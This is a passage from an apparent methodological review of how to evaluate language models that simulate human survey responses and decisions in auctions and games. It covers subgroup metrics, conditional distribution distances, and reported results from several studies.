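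Their overall score is the cube root of accuracy × adaptability × structure. Accuracy is 1 minus the group-average distance, and adaptability compares the typical distance between the model's groups with that between the human groups. In their example, three groups average 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A model scores 0 if it gives all three groups the same answers or swaps the answers of the second and third groups. A model that exaggerates the differences between groups scores 0.82.

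However, a complete reversal barely lowers the score. If a model swaps the answers of the first and third groups, every distance between two groups stays the same, so adaptability and structure are both perfect. Accuracy falls only to 0.87, and the overall score is 0.95, higher than the exaggerating model's. Detecting this error requires checking the sign of the difference between groups.

Models can reverse the differences between subgroups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a survey in which adults under 35 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden scored 0.89 to 1.30 points higher for loneliness than those aged 65 or over, on a scale from 3 to 9. The study prompted three models to answer as one person of a given age group and country. Mistral Small 4 simulated older people as lonelier than younger ones in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6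 Terra did so in Italy and Poland, whichever of three wordings the prompt used. Both models greatly overestimated loneliness among older people. This fits a common stereotype, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right everywhere, but in France its averages for the young and the old were both about 0.7 points too low. The gap between them, 0.93, was still close to the real 1.00 because equal errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, just as opposite errors cancel in a pooled average. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's average as well as the difference.

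Asking for percentages helped here too. GPT-5.6 Terra's gap then came within 0.04 points of the human gap in France and Italy, but was still off by 0.5 to 0.6 points in Poland and Sweden.

### Which groups fare worst

When Gong and colleagues put US policy questions to GPT-4o-mini, the model's errors varied more with ideology than with race or gender. The Wasserstein distance averaged 0.090 over all groups. With the question's topic held constant, it was about 0.015 higher for conservatives than for moderates. The differences between men and women and between white and non-white respondents were about 0.001.

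Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, found larger ethnic differences in Singapore. They used 214 questions from the World Values Survey and 98 groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. Models had to name each group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on the pairs set aside for testing. Seven smaller open models averaged 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24.

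Training the open models on the most common answers of other groups raised their accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Tan and colleagues report that it also widened the disparity between groups in the distance between wrong answers and the right one. To measure disparity, they divided the difference between the worst and best groups' errors by the worst group's error, and this ratio can grow simply because all the errors shrink. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the errors ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 of the scale before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 after it. Every group's error fell, and although the ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.33, the absolute difference between the worst and best groups fell from 0.081 to 0.070.

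Scoring only the most common answer also rewards exaggeration. The exaggerating model in the two-group example above would score 100%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their target can silence minorities within a group.

### What a longer profile adds

An obvious remedy is to tell the model more about each person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested this with eleven models on party preference, attitudes to immigration, religious stance and reactions to a Chinese company's stock collapse. For the first three tasks, they had 76 to 200 facts about each respondent and gradually added them to the prompt in random order. Predictions of individual answers improved, but by less at each step. Large models kept benefiting from longer profiles after smaller models had levelled off. Models built to reason at length had no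 consistent advantage.

Most of the facts were nearly useless on their own. Wang and colleagues found that the median fact reduced the uncertainty about a person's answer by between 1.0% and 1.7%. When the reductions from all the facts were added up, the most informative fifth of the facts accounted for about half of the sum and the least informative half for 15–22%. These shares are rough because the sum counts overlapping information more than once, but they explain why ten well-chosen facts can be more informative than fifty random ones. Choosing facts this way requires human answers to the target question, which a researcher who needs a simulation may not have.

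More accurate individual predictions did not always bring the pooled answers closer to the population's distribution. In 26% of the steps, one measure improved while the other worsened. When Qwen3-235B received the first fifth of the facts in the party task, its accuracy more than doubled, but its distance from the population's distribution grew by 6%. On immigration, going from 12.5% to 25% of the facts raised the same model's accuracy by 9% in relative terms. But the share of its answers that were "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further above the 31% of people who had chosen it, and the total variation distance rose from 0.197 to 0.218.

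Simulating more people didn't remove the error either. The distance levelled off well above zero after about 50 to 100 simulated people, whereas samples of real answers kept getting closer to the population. Because the distance was computed over all groups pooled together, even the steps that reduced it do not show that the model got any particular group right.

Extra information can also reduce accuracy. In the loneliness study, Mistral's group averages were less accurate in all four countries when the prompt stated the person's age than when it gave only the country.

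### Why finer groups do not settle the matter

As the groups being checked get smaller, surveys soon have too few people in each one. Five traits with five levels each would make 3,125 groups, which is more groups than many surveys have respondents. Even with a very large survey, Gong and colleagues used coarse groups to keep each sample large. The loneliness survey had only 98 older Poles, and its estimate of the Polish age gap has a 95% interval from 0.57 to 1.63 points. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a score for how answers relate to people's other characteristics fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives, but the interval for the 215 conservatives ran from 0.00 to 0.65.

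Researchers often leave out small groups. Tan and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 respondents, which removed 19 of the 32 combinations of age and ethnicity and 7.5% of the respondents. This is statistically reasonable, but the people it excludes are disproportionately members of small minorities.

A model can be accurate for each trait separately and still be wrong about combinations of traits. Suppose young men and old women all answer yes, young women and old men all answer no, and the four groups are equally large. Then half of men, half of women, half of the young and half of the old answer yes. A model that predicts 50% yes for everyone has no error for men, women, the young or the old, but is off by 50 percentage points for each of the four combinations.

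A model may also score better on familiar groups because it has memorised poll results. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026), who works at the company Minds AI Labs, calculated unpublished results for three groups, each defined by four traits, from a US survey about recent life events. Neither simulating respondents nor asking directly for the group's percentages did better than repeating the national percentages, which were off by 7.0 points on average. Three groups are too few for a general conclusion. Doudkin also found that a model can match published national figures without simulating people. Across nine pairings of a model with a survey, asking for the national percentages gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated respondents who each gave their own answers.

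Even a large, well-sampled group combines people who differ, so the inequality at the start of this section also applies within it. For example, suppose half of graduates in their thirties know what a proposed policy would cost. If 10% of those who know support it and 90% of the others do, the group is evenly split. A model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance of support matches the group perfectly but is off by 40 percentage points for each half. Dividing the group further by age, sex or education may not separate the halves, because they differ in what they know. People with the same demographics can also want different things, as when one bidder in an auction values the item at twice what another does.

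### What a report should contain

A study that claims a match within groups should give readers enough to find the errors that its averages hide:

- The groups, chosen before seeing the model's results, with the number of respondents in each and the share of the population that belongs to no tested group.
- The pooled distance, the group average with its weights stated, and the worst-group distance, each next to its noise floor.
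- Each group's human and model averages, and the signed difference between groups, so that a reversal is visible.
- The spread of answers within groups, and the between-group share of variance calculated from human and simulated samples of equal size.
- The score of a baseline that gives every group the same overall human distribution and, where human data allow it, of a table of answers by demographic group.
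- The elicitation method, which da Silva and colleagues found also affects the measured variation between groups, the exact prompts and the rate of invalid replies in each group.

The report should also state the source of the human data. Li and colleagues had two surveys of the same countries from the same year, one with randomly recruited respondents and one with volunteers from online panels. The French age gap in loneliness was 1.00 points in the first and 0.52 in the second, and the choice of survey changed which way of questioning GPT-5.6 Terra gave results closer to the French data.

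## Comparing decisions that depend on private information

Many decisions depend on private information, which only the person deciding knows, such as what an item is worth to a bidder. To simulate such decisions, a model has to match p(a | t, c), the distribution of the decision a among people with private information t in situation c, for every t that occurs. In BehaviorBench's notation, t is part of the person's characteristics x.

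Comparing bids within demographic groups is no substitute for comparing them at each private value. In laboratory auctions, the experimenter usually assigns each bidder a value at random and pays the winner based on it, so men and women, or young and old, have the same distribution of values. A model that ignores the values can therefore match the distribution of bids in every demographic group.

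### The right bids from the wrong bidders

Suppose each bidder's value is $10 or $20 with equal chance. People bid $6 if their value is $10 and $14 if it is $20. One model bids $6 or $14 at random, regardless of the value. Another reverses the human bids, bidding $14 if the value is $10 and $6 if it is $20.

| | Bid at value 10 | Bid at value 20 | Pooled distance | Average conditional total variation | Average conditional Wasserstein |
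|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 14 | | | |
| Random model | 6 or 14 | 6 or 14 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Reversing model | 14 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

In each row, half of all bids are 6 and half are 14, so both models match the overall bid distribution exactly. The last two columns give the average of the distances at the two values. At a value of 10, half of the random model's bids would have to move 8 dollars, from 14 to 6, so the Wasserstein distance is 4. It is also 4 at a value of 20. All of the reversing model's bids would have to move 8 dollars, so its distance is 8 at both values. Both models sometimes bid 14 when the value is 10, which no person in the example does.

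Either model would still be adequate for some purposes, such as predicting the seller's average revenue. Suppose two such bidders compete, the higher bid wins, the winner pays that bid, and a coin toss settles ties. The seller receives 12 dollars on average whether people or either model place the bids, because revenue depends only on the bids. But when the two values differ, the bidder with the higher value always wins among people, wins half the time with the random model, and never wins with the reversing model. The winner's average profit is 5.50 dollars among people, 3.00 with the random model, and 0.50 with the reversing model.

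Even the revenue forecast fails if conditions change. If nine in ten bidders had a value of 20, people's average bid would rise from 10 to 13.20, but the random model's average would stay at 10 and the reversing model's would fall to 6.80. Researchers often want a simulation because they have no human data for new conditions.

### Joint and average conditional distances

Instead of working value by value, a researcher can treat each pair (t, a) as one observation and measure the distance between the joint distributions of human and model pairs. With total variation this gives the same number as the average conditional distance, provided that t has the same distribution p(t) on both sides:

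½ Σ_t Σ_a |p(t) p(a|t) − p(t) q(a|t)| = Σ_t p(t) ½ Σ_a |p(a|t) − q(a|t)|

Here p(a|t) and q(a|t) are the human and model distributions in the same situation c. The factor p(t) multiplies both terms on the left, so it can move outside the absolute value. *A note on Sarnak processes* (2024) proves the case where one of the two distributions does not depend on t, as in the random bidding model, and the same algebra works in general. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also has this property.

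Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, show that the joint Wasserstein distance can never exceed the average conditional distance but can be much smaller. The average conditional distance measures the least change needed to turn the model's pairs into the human ones by changing only the decisions and keeping every t fixed. The joint distance also allows changes to t, which may reduce the total change needed.

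In the auction example, changing a value from 10 to 20 is a distance of 10 dollars, and changing a bid from 14 to 6 is a distance of only 8. The joint distance uses the smaller change, so the reversing model's joint distance is 8, the same as its average conditional distance. But if the researcher records values in tens of dollars and bids in dollars, changing the value is a distance of only 1, and the joint distance falls to 1. The reversing model then gets the same score as one that bids one dollar too much at each value. Chemseddine and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, in which the average conditional distance is n times the joint distance and n can be arbitrarily large.

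One solution is to forbid any movement between different values of t, which makes the two distances equal. A practical approximation is to multiply t by a large constant before computing the joint distance, so that changing t adds much more to the distance. Some movement between nearly equal values may be desirable, because a human bidder with a value of 12.31 may have no exact counterpart in the simulated sample.

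These results assume the same distribution of t on both sides. The easiest way to ensure this is to give the model exactly the values that the human bidders had. If that is impossible, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, recommend weighting each simulated case by the frequency of its t among the humans divided by its frequency in the simulation. If half of the human bidders but 80% of the simulated bidders have a value of 20, each simulated high-value bid gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each low-value bid gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. With many pieces of private information, these ratios become hard to estimate, and *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) warns that tests based on them may then perform poorly.

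### Few people share the same information

If values can be any amount, almost no two bidders have the same one, so the data contain only one bid at each value. Lee and colleagues consider statistical tests that have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whenever humans and the model follow the same conditional distribution, whatever that distribution is. They prove that if t and the decision vary continuously, such a test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference, however large the sample.

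A sufficiently irregular shared rule could explain any data. Suppose a person with private value t = 12.31 bids 8, and the model with t = 12.32 bids 11. They may follow different rules, or they may share one that jumps up and down between neighbouring values. No finite sample can exclude the second explanation. The problem disappears if t takes only a few values, each shared by many people. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows this contrast for the closely related problem of testing whether two variables are independent given a third.

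When private information is continuous, a researcher has to assume something about how people's decisions depend on it. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual options, including a known formula for the relationship, a restriction on its shape, and smoothness. In an auction, smoothness means people with nearly equal values have nearly equal distributions of bids. A plausible shape restriction is that bids do not fall as values rise.

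Smoothness justifies grouping similar values into bins and comparing humans and the model within each bin, but the bins must be narrow. Suppose values are spread evenly from 10 to 20 and people bid 70% of their value. In a single bin, the human bids are spread evenly from 7 to 14. A model that draws its bids evenly from that range, ignoring its value, matches the human bids in the bin perfectly, even though its average conditional Wasserstein distance is 2.33 dollars. With two equal bins, a model that matches the human bids in each bin but ignores its value within the bin has an average distance of 1.17 dollars.

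Narrower bins hold fewer people, which raises the noise floor. For 200 evenly split yes/no decisions, such as whether to accept an offer, the floor is about 0.03 when the decisions are pooled and 0.12 when they are divided into 20 bins of ten. Averaging over bins does not lower the floor, and neither does averaging over questions. Lowering it to 0.03 in every bin would require 200 decisions per bin, or 4,000 in total.

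Model decisions are easier to collect than human ones, since a researcher can sample as many as needed at each t. Sampling only ten per cell would raise the noise from 0.12 to 0.18. A researcher designing a new human experiment can also reduce the problem by using only a few values of t and assigning each to many people.

### Comparing decision rules

A fitted rule uses all the data. In the auction example, a straight line through people's bids has a slope of 0.8, so a bidder whose value is 10 dollars higher bids 8 dollars more on average. The slope is 0 for the random model and −0.8 for the reversing model, so the sign is enough to detect the reversal. However, the line leaves out the spread of bids at each value. If people with a value of 10 always bid 6, a model that bids 4 or 8 with equal chance at that value can have the same line.

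*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of preferences instead of a line. The decision is how to divide the 1,440 minutes of a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. Qi and colleagues used 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey and asked five language models to divide the day as people with the same characteristics. They assumed that a person with characteristics x divides the day to maximise

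Σ_j w_j(x) ln(h_j), where w_j(x) = θ_j · x

and h_j is the number of minutes spent on activity j. The best choice gives each activity a share of the day equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Fitting θ separately to the human and the simulated days shows how each characteristic shifts time between activities.

Claude 3.7's coefficients were closest to those of people, with an average gap of 0.094, compared with 0.189 for Qwen 2.5. Being Black was associated with more leisure in the human data (a coefficient of 0.164), but with less in the simulated days of all five language models. The fitted preferences also changed less than ordinary regression coefficients when the researchers altered the mix of people. After a change in the racial mix, the preference coefficients moved by 15% of their size, compared with 75% for the regression coefficients. This stability is useful for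 predicting decisions under new conditions.

Some details of the study weaken its findings. The largest consistent gaps concerned Black and married people, but the prompt printed in the paper lists sex, age, race, education and income without marital status. If the study used that prompt unchanged, the language models had no information about marital status, so the gap for married people can't show how they weigh it. The prompt is also about a typical day, whereas the survey records what people did on one particular day. Qi and colleagues set θ to zero for "other activities" as a reference point. Under the printed formula, this would assign no time to those activities, but people spend an average of 349 minutes a day on them. A zero reference would make sense if the weights were exp(θ_j · x), so the estimates may come from a different formula.

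*XChoice* conditions on demographics, but the same method works with private information as x. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, come closer to this with a game in which two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Here t is a player's social value orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. The researchers gave eight language models the orientations of human participants and fitted a curve at each of the six decision points:

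P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁t))

The parameter β₁ shows how the chance of stopping changes with t. It was negative at every decision point except the last one in one version of the game, so the simulated players mostly stopped less often the more they cared about others, as people do. But Saponara and colleagues averaged over the orientations before measuring the distance from human play, which is not enough, as the reversing bidder shows. A stronger test would fit the same curves to the human decisions and compare β₀ and β₁.

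Auction researchers often use a theoretical rule as the common reference. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, calculate the bid b*(t) that theory prescribes for each bidder's information. They then divide the average absolute deviation from it by the average prescribed bid:

100 × E|b − b*(t)| / E[b*(t)]

This measure accounts for each bidder's value and allows comparisons between auction formats, but it ignores the direction of the errors. If the best strategy is to bid one's value, a population that always bids 10% above it and a model that always bids 10% below it both score 10. Shah and colleagues therefore report direction separately.

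They also had to reconstruct the human bids, because published experiments rarely include individual ones. For one experiment they assumed that 50% of bids were at the theoretical level, 40% above it and 10% below, and they set the size of the overbids to match a published average. Their reconstruction multiplies b*(t) by a random ratio with the same distribution at every t. This assumes how bids depend on values, so researchers could not use it to test whether a model gets that dependence right. Shah and colleagues limit their conclusions to directions and to comparisons between formats.

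### Classifiers and scores for single decisions

A classifier can compare the decisions without bins or a formula for the decision rule. The researcher mixes equal numbers of human and model pairs (t, a), trains the classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on pairs it has not seen. Lee and colleagues show that the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the joint distributions. If t has the same distribution in the human and model data, TV also equals the distance between the conditional distributions of a at each t, averaged over t. In the auction example, the best classifier would be right 75% of the time for the random model and 100% for the reversing one. A classifier that saw only the bids would do no better than chance.

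If the classifier's accuracy is A, the distance is at least 2A − 1, apart from sampling error. On 200 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the bound has a standard error of about 0.07. An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove a match, because a better classifier or more training data might reveal a difference. The impossibility result also applies to the classifier, which detects differences only if they form a pattern it can learn.

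Some tests that resemble this one are much easier to pass. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes "Turing tests" in which Mei and colleagues measured how common each model's answers to economic games were among people. On average, a model's answers were more common than a random person's. A model can pass such a test by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always chooses A passes, but a classifier could still tell its answers from people's with 70% accuracy, because every B comes from a person.

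Scoring each decision separately also avoids bins. For each person, the model assigns probabilities to the possible decisions given that person's t, and the researcher calculates the log-loss for the person's actual decision. One decision at each value of t is enough because the score doesn't require estimating the human distribution at that value. The expected log-loss is the average conditional Kullback-Leibler divergence plus a term for how unpredictable people's decisions are given t. That term is the same for every model tested on the same people, so it cancels when comparing two models.

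The entropy of people's decisions given their private information t cancels when two models' average log-losses are subtracted, but it remains in the log-loss of a single model. If 80% of people with a certain t accept an offer, a model that states 80% has an average log-loss of 0.500 and a model that states 50% has one of 0.693. The difference, 0.193, is the less accurate model's divergence from people. A researcher who saw only the 0.500 could not tell that it is the best possible score.

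*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) used this method to evaluate a model, also called Centaur, on people whose choices were excluded from its training. Averaged over experiments, the log-loss was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the Llama model it was built from and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama.

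Log-loss suits choices between a few options. For bids in dollars, any prediction that gives the actual bid zero probability gets an infinite penalty, whether it is slightly off or wildly wrong. The continuous ranked probability score accounts for how far the predicted bids are from the actual one, and it needs only sampled bids. It is E|B − b| − ½ E|B − B′|, where b is the person's bid and B and B′ are independent draws from the model at the same t. In the auction example, the score is 0 for the perfect model, 2 for the random model and 8 for the reversing model.

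### Several decision variables at once

People often make several choices at once. Suppose two identical items are for sale in separate auctions, and each bidder wants only one. People who place the same value on an item bid 14 on one and 6 on the other, and are equally likely to favour either. A model that bids 14 or 6 on each item independently, with equal probability, matches the distribution of their bids on each item. But in a quarter of cases it bids 14 on both and risks buying both. This is the same failure to match a joint distribution described at the start of the report, but here it occurs among people with the same private information.

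The target is therefore p(a₁, a₂ | t, c). *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) proves an inequality that lets a researcher check the decisions in sequence. At a fixed t, the total variation distance for the pair of decisions is at most the distance for the first decision plus the distance for the second given the first, averaged over people's first decisions. In the two-item example, the distance for the first bid is 0. Given a first bid of 14, people always bid 6 on the other item and the model does so half the time, so the distance for the second bid is 0.5. The distance for the pair is also 0.5, which equals the bound.

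Each additional decision variable leaves fewer people in each cell. Two yes/no decisions have four possible combinations, so with 20 values of t, 200 people would be divided among 80 cells. A classifier that takes t and all the decisions as input is often more practical, although it needs enough data to learn how the decisions depend on each other.

### Predicting the next move or playing the whole game

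In repeated play, each decision also depends on what has happened so far, so a comparison must also condition on that history. A researcher can test prediction by showing the model a person's actual history and asking for that person's next move, then showing the real move and asking again. The researcher can instead test free simulation, which is needed to replace the participants, by having the model play from the start with its own earlier moves and their results as its history.

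A model can predict people's choices well and still simulate them poorly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a task of 100 trials and two options. One option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning after 50 trials. Someone who learns from the payouts mostly repeats their previous choice and switches options soon after the swap. A simple rule that repeats the previous choice with 90% probability predicts that person well on nearly every trial. But when the rule generates its own sequence of choices, its occasional switches don't depend on the payouts, so it doesn't come to choose the better option more often.

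Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama 3.1 70B, but when it played by itself, its choices shifted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it chose both about equally often. Llama adapted more as it should. The result shows that one model can predict choices better than another and still simulate them less well. It doesn't directly show how far Centaur is from humans, because the reference behaviour in this task came from a standard mathematical model of learning and not from people.

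Namazova and colleagues did have human data for another task, in which people explore a less familiar option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but the choices it generated itself did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, based on simulated runs in which Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree, according to a parameter fitted to the choices. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often the best option was chosen as the remaining trials ran down. A simulation can match people on one summary of behaviour but not on another, so researchers should choose the summaries in advance, according to what they want to learn.

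Small prediction errors can add up during free simulation. *ROTE* (2026) gives the chance of reproducing k steps of a known sequence without error as the product of the k terms (1 − ε_j), where ε_j is the chance of an error at step j when all earlier steps were correct. With a 2% chance of error at each step, a model reproduces all 50 steps of a sequence only 36% of the time. Exact reproduction is too strict a test of simulated people because no other person would repeat someone's choices exactly either.

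The inequality for several decisions gives a more suitable bound because a game is a sequence of moves. The total variation distance between human and simulated games is at most the sum of the average distances at each move, measured on human histories. If the model's distribution of next moves is off by 0.02 each time, ten-move games differ by at most 0.2. For 100 moves the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds 1. Very accurate prediction of each move therefore ensures good simulation only for short games.

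In a long game, the model can also reach histories that people never produce, such as 40 losing choices in a row after the swap. Human records contain no next move for such a history, so neither training nor testing on them shows what the model will do there. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) separates the two sources of error for artificial players that follow fixed rules. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next action well when given the true history, which suggests that some of their errors in free simulation came from difficulty keeping to a rule over many steps rather than applying it at a single step.

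In BehaviorBench's repeated-game task, Huang and colleagues always show the model a person's real earlier rounds, so the scores measure how well it predicts later choices. The distributional score pools results across histories, so errors after different histories can cancel out.

In games with several players, researchers must also choose the simulated player's opponents. If the opponents' moves are recorded from human play, they stay the same even when the simulated player acts differently from the original participant. A free simulation needs opponents that respond, either other simulated players or real people. With simulated opponents, an error by one player also changes the history that all the others respond to.

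## What auctions, games and operations experiments show

In studies of auctions, inventory orders and strategic games, language models often reproduce the direction in which a rule change shifts people's decisions, but seldom the full distribution of those decisions. Few of these studies test whether the models' decisions depend on private information as people's do, which would require comparing p(a | t, c) between models and people for each piece of information t.

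### Seven auction formats

Shah and colleagues ran auctions between three copies of the same model. In the private-value formats, the prompt gave each bidder only its own value for the item. In the common-value formats, the item was worth the same to everyone, and the prompt gave each bidder only a noisy signal of that worth. All bidders were instructed to maximise expected profit. Each then submitted one sealed bid or, in the clock formats, decided each time the price rose whether to stay in.

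In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the theoretical bid is the bidder's own value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, and the theoretical bid with three bidders is two thirds of the bidder's value. The table shows six of the seven formats. The scores are the percentage deviations from the theoretical bid described in the previous section.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
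|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 |
| First-price, independent private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Open clock, related private values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | too few bids | no bids |

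The scores give a rough check on how closely bids follow values. Independent private values were spread evenly from 0 to 49. A bidder who ignored the value and always made the average theoretical bid would score 50, and one who drew bids at random from the right distribution would score 67. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini scored between 3 and 28 in these formats, so their bids must follow their values fairly closely. Llama 3 8B scored 54.9 in the second-price format, worse than the 50 it would have scored by bidding 24.50 every time.

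However, this only compares the models with theory, because the reconstructed human bids can't show how people's errors vary with value.

The sizes of the models' errors did not reliably match those of people. The close match in first-price auctions, 24.8 for people and 24.1 for Claude, may be a coincidence, because the score depends on the number of bidders. Someone who always bid their full value would score 50 with three bidders, 25 with five and 11 with ten, and the human experiment had five or ten. The direction of the errors often differed too. In second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. Of GPT-4o's bids that differed from the bidder's value by more than 2%, 81% were below it.

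The models matched people better on which formats produced larger errors. People, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. Eight of the ten pairs of private-value formats had the same order for GPT-4o as for people, but a random ranking of five formats would do at least that well 12% of the time. The large gap between first-price and second-price auctions is therefore better evidence than the overall ranking. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, made almost no errors with private values, so the formats could not be ranked by its errors. The three models that preserved the order date from August 2024 to February 2025, and stronger models may behave more like GPT-5-mini.

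Shah and colleagues also tested instructions that describe a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising-price auction, a wording that leads people to bid closer to what the item is worth to them. It lowered GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. Shah and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to its already bidding nearly truthfully. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not an error almost twice as large.

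In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, and in 2 of 30 auctions where late bids extended the end time. Field data from eBay and Amazon show a difference in the same direction.

### Reserve prices and newspaper orders

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, studied sellers instead of bidders. In each of 60 rounds, a seller in a second-price auction sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, below which the item stays unsold. The seller knows how many bidders there are (1, 4, 7 or 10) and how their values are distributed, but not the values themselves. The researchers gave three models the demographic profiles of 40 participants in an earlier human experiment.

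| | Mean reserve price | Standard deviation | Mean profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

These figures pool all rounds. Feng and colleagues also compared average reserve prices for each number of bidders, a conditional comparison, though only of averages. People's average kept rising with the number of bidders and reached nearly 40 with ten. The models' averages rose between one and four bidders and then stayed between 20 and 26.

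These reserve prices are too low to maximise profit, although Feng and colleagues describe the models as rational profit-maximisers. In one of the paper's two value distributions, the chance that a bidder's value is below r is (r/100)^(1/3). With one bidder, a reserve price of r then earns r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3)) on average, which is highest when (r/100)^(1/3) = 3/4, or r = 42. In theory, the best reserve price is the same for any number of bidders, and for the other distribution it is 63. The models earned slightly more than people because reserve prices matter little when several bidders compete, and extreme prices, like some that people set, lose sales.

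The researchers then showed each model the first 30 rounds of one person's decisions and had it play the other 30. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's prices and the person's prices. The gap averaged 0.62 without the history, 0.31 when the prompt asked the model to copy the person, and 0.40 when it asked the model to use the history only as a reference. Two independent samples of 30 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.2, so copying removed most of the detectable error.

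The second task was the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Demand was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the seller knew the cost c and price p of a paper. The most profitable order on average is 300 × (p − c)/p. Here the models did stay close to the optimum, while people's orders varied widely around it.

### Replicated effects and mismatched distributions

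*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) is the broadest comparison in operations research. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama and Qwen, in nine experiments on inventory, forecasting, auctions, queues and supply chains. Several laboratories had recently repeated all nine with human participants. The models received the same instructions as the human participants and played the same number of rounds.

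Zhang and colleagues counted an effect as replicated if it had the right direction and a p-value below 0.01. Their table shows success in 54 of 99 combinations of model and experiment, although they conclude that the models largely reproduce the human results. The two best models, Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B, each replicated seven of the nine experiments, while Llama 3.2 3B replicated one.

Some hypotheses were easy to confirm. In the forecasting experiment, α measures how far people move their next forecast in response to their last error. The best α is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, and the hypothesis is that people overreact in the stable market and underreact in the unstable one. Any forecaster with an α between 0 and 0.94 in both markets confirms this, and all 11 models did. But they reacted much less than people. GPT-4 had an α of 0.16 in the stable market and 0.33 in the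 unstable one, compared with 0.59 and 0.89 for people. In the newsvendor experiment, the hypothesis is that people order too little of high-profit goods and too much of low-profit ones, which a model would confirm by always ordering the average demand.

Low variation in a model's decisions also makes statistical significance easier to reach. A t-test divides the difference between two conditions by a quantity proportional to the standard deviation of the decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reserve prices had a third of the human standard deviation, so an effect a third as large as the human one gives the same t-statistic. A model can therefore pass a hypothesis test partly because its decisions vary too little.

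Zhang and colleagues compared model and human distributions using the Wasserstein distance, with the distance between human samples from different laboratories as a benchmark. All 11 models differed substantially from the human samples. For Llama 3.3 70B, they separated the difference in means from the difference in standard deviations. In four of the nine experiments (reserve prices, forecasting, newsvendor orders, and a supply chain with four firms), they attributed more than 70% of the distance to the difference in standard deviations. In the first-price auction and the queueing experiment, the difference in means mattered more. The percentages are only a guide, because the two differences do not generally add up to the Wasserstein distance.

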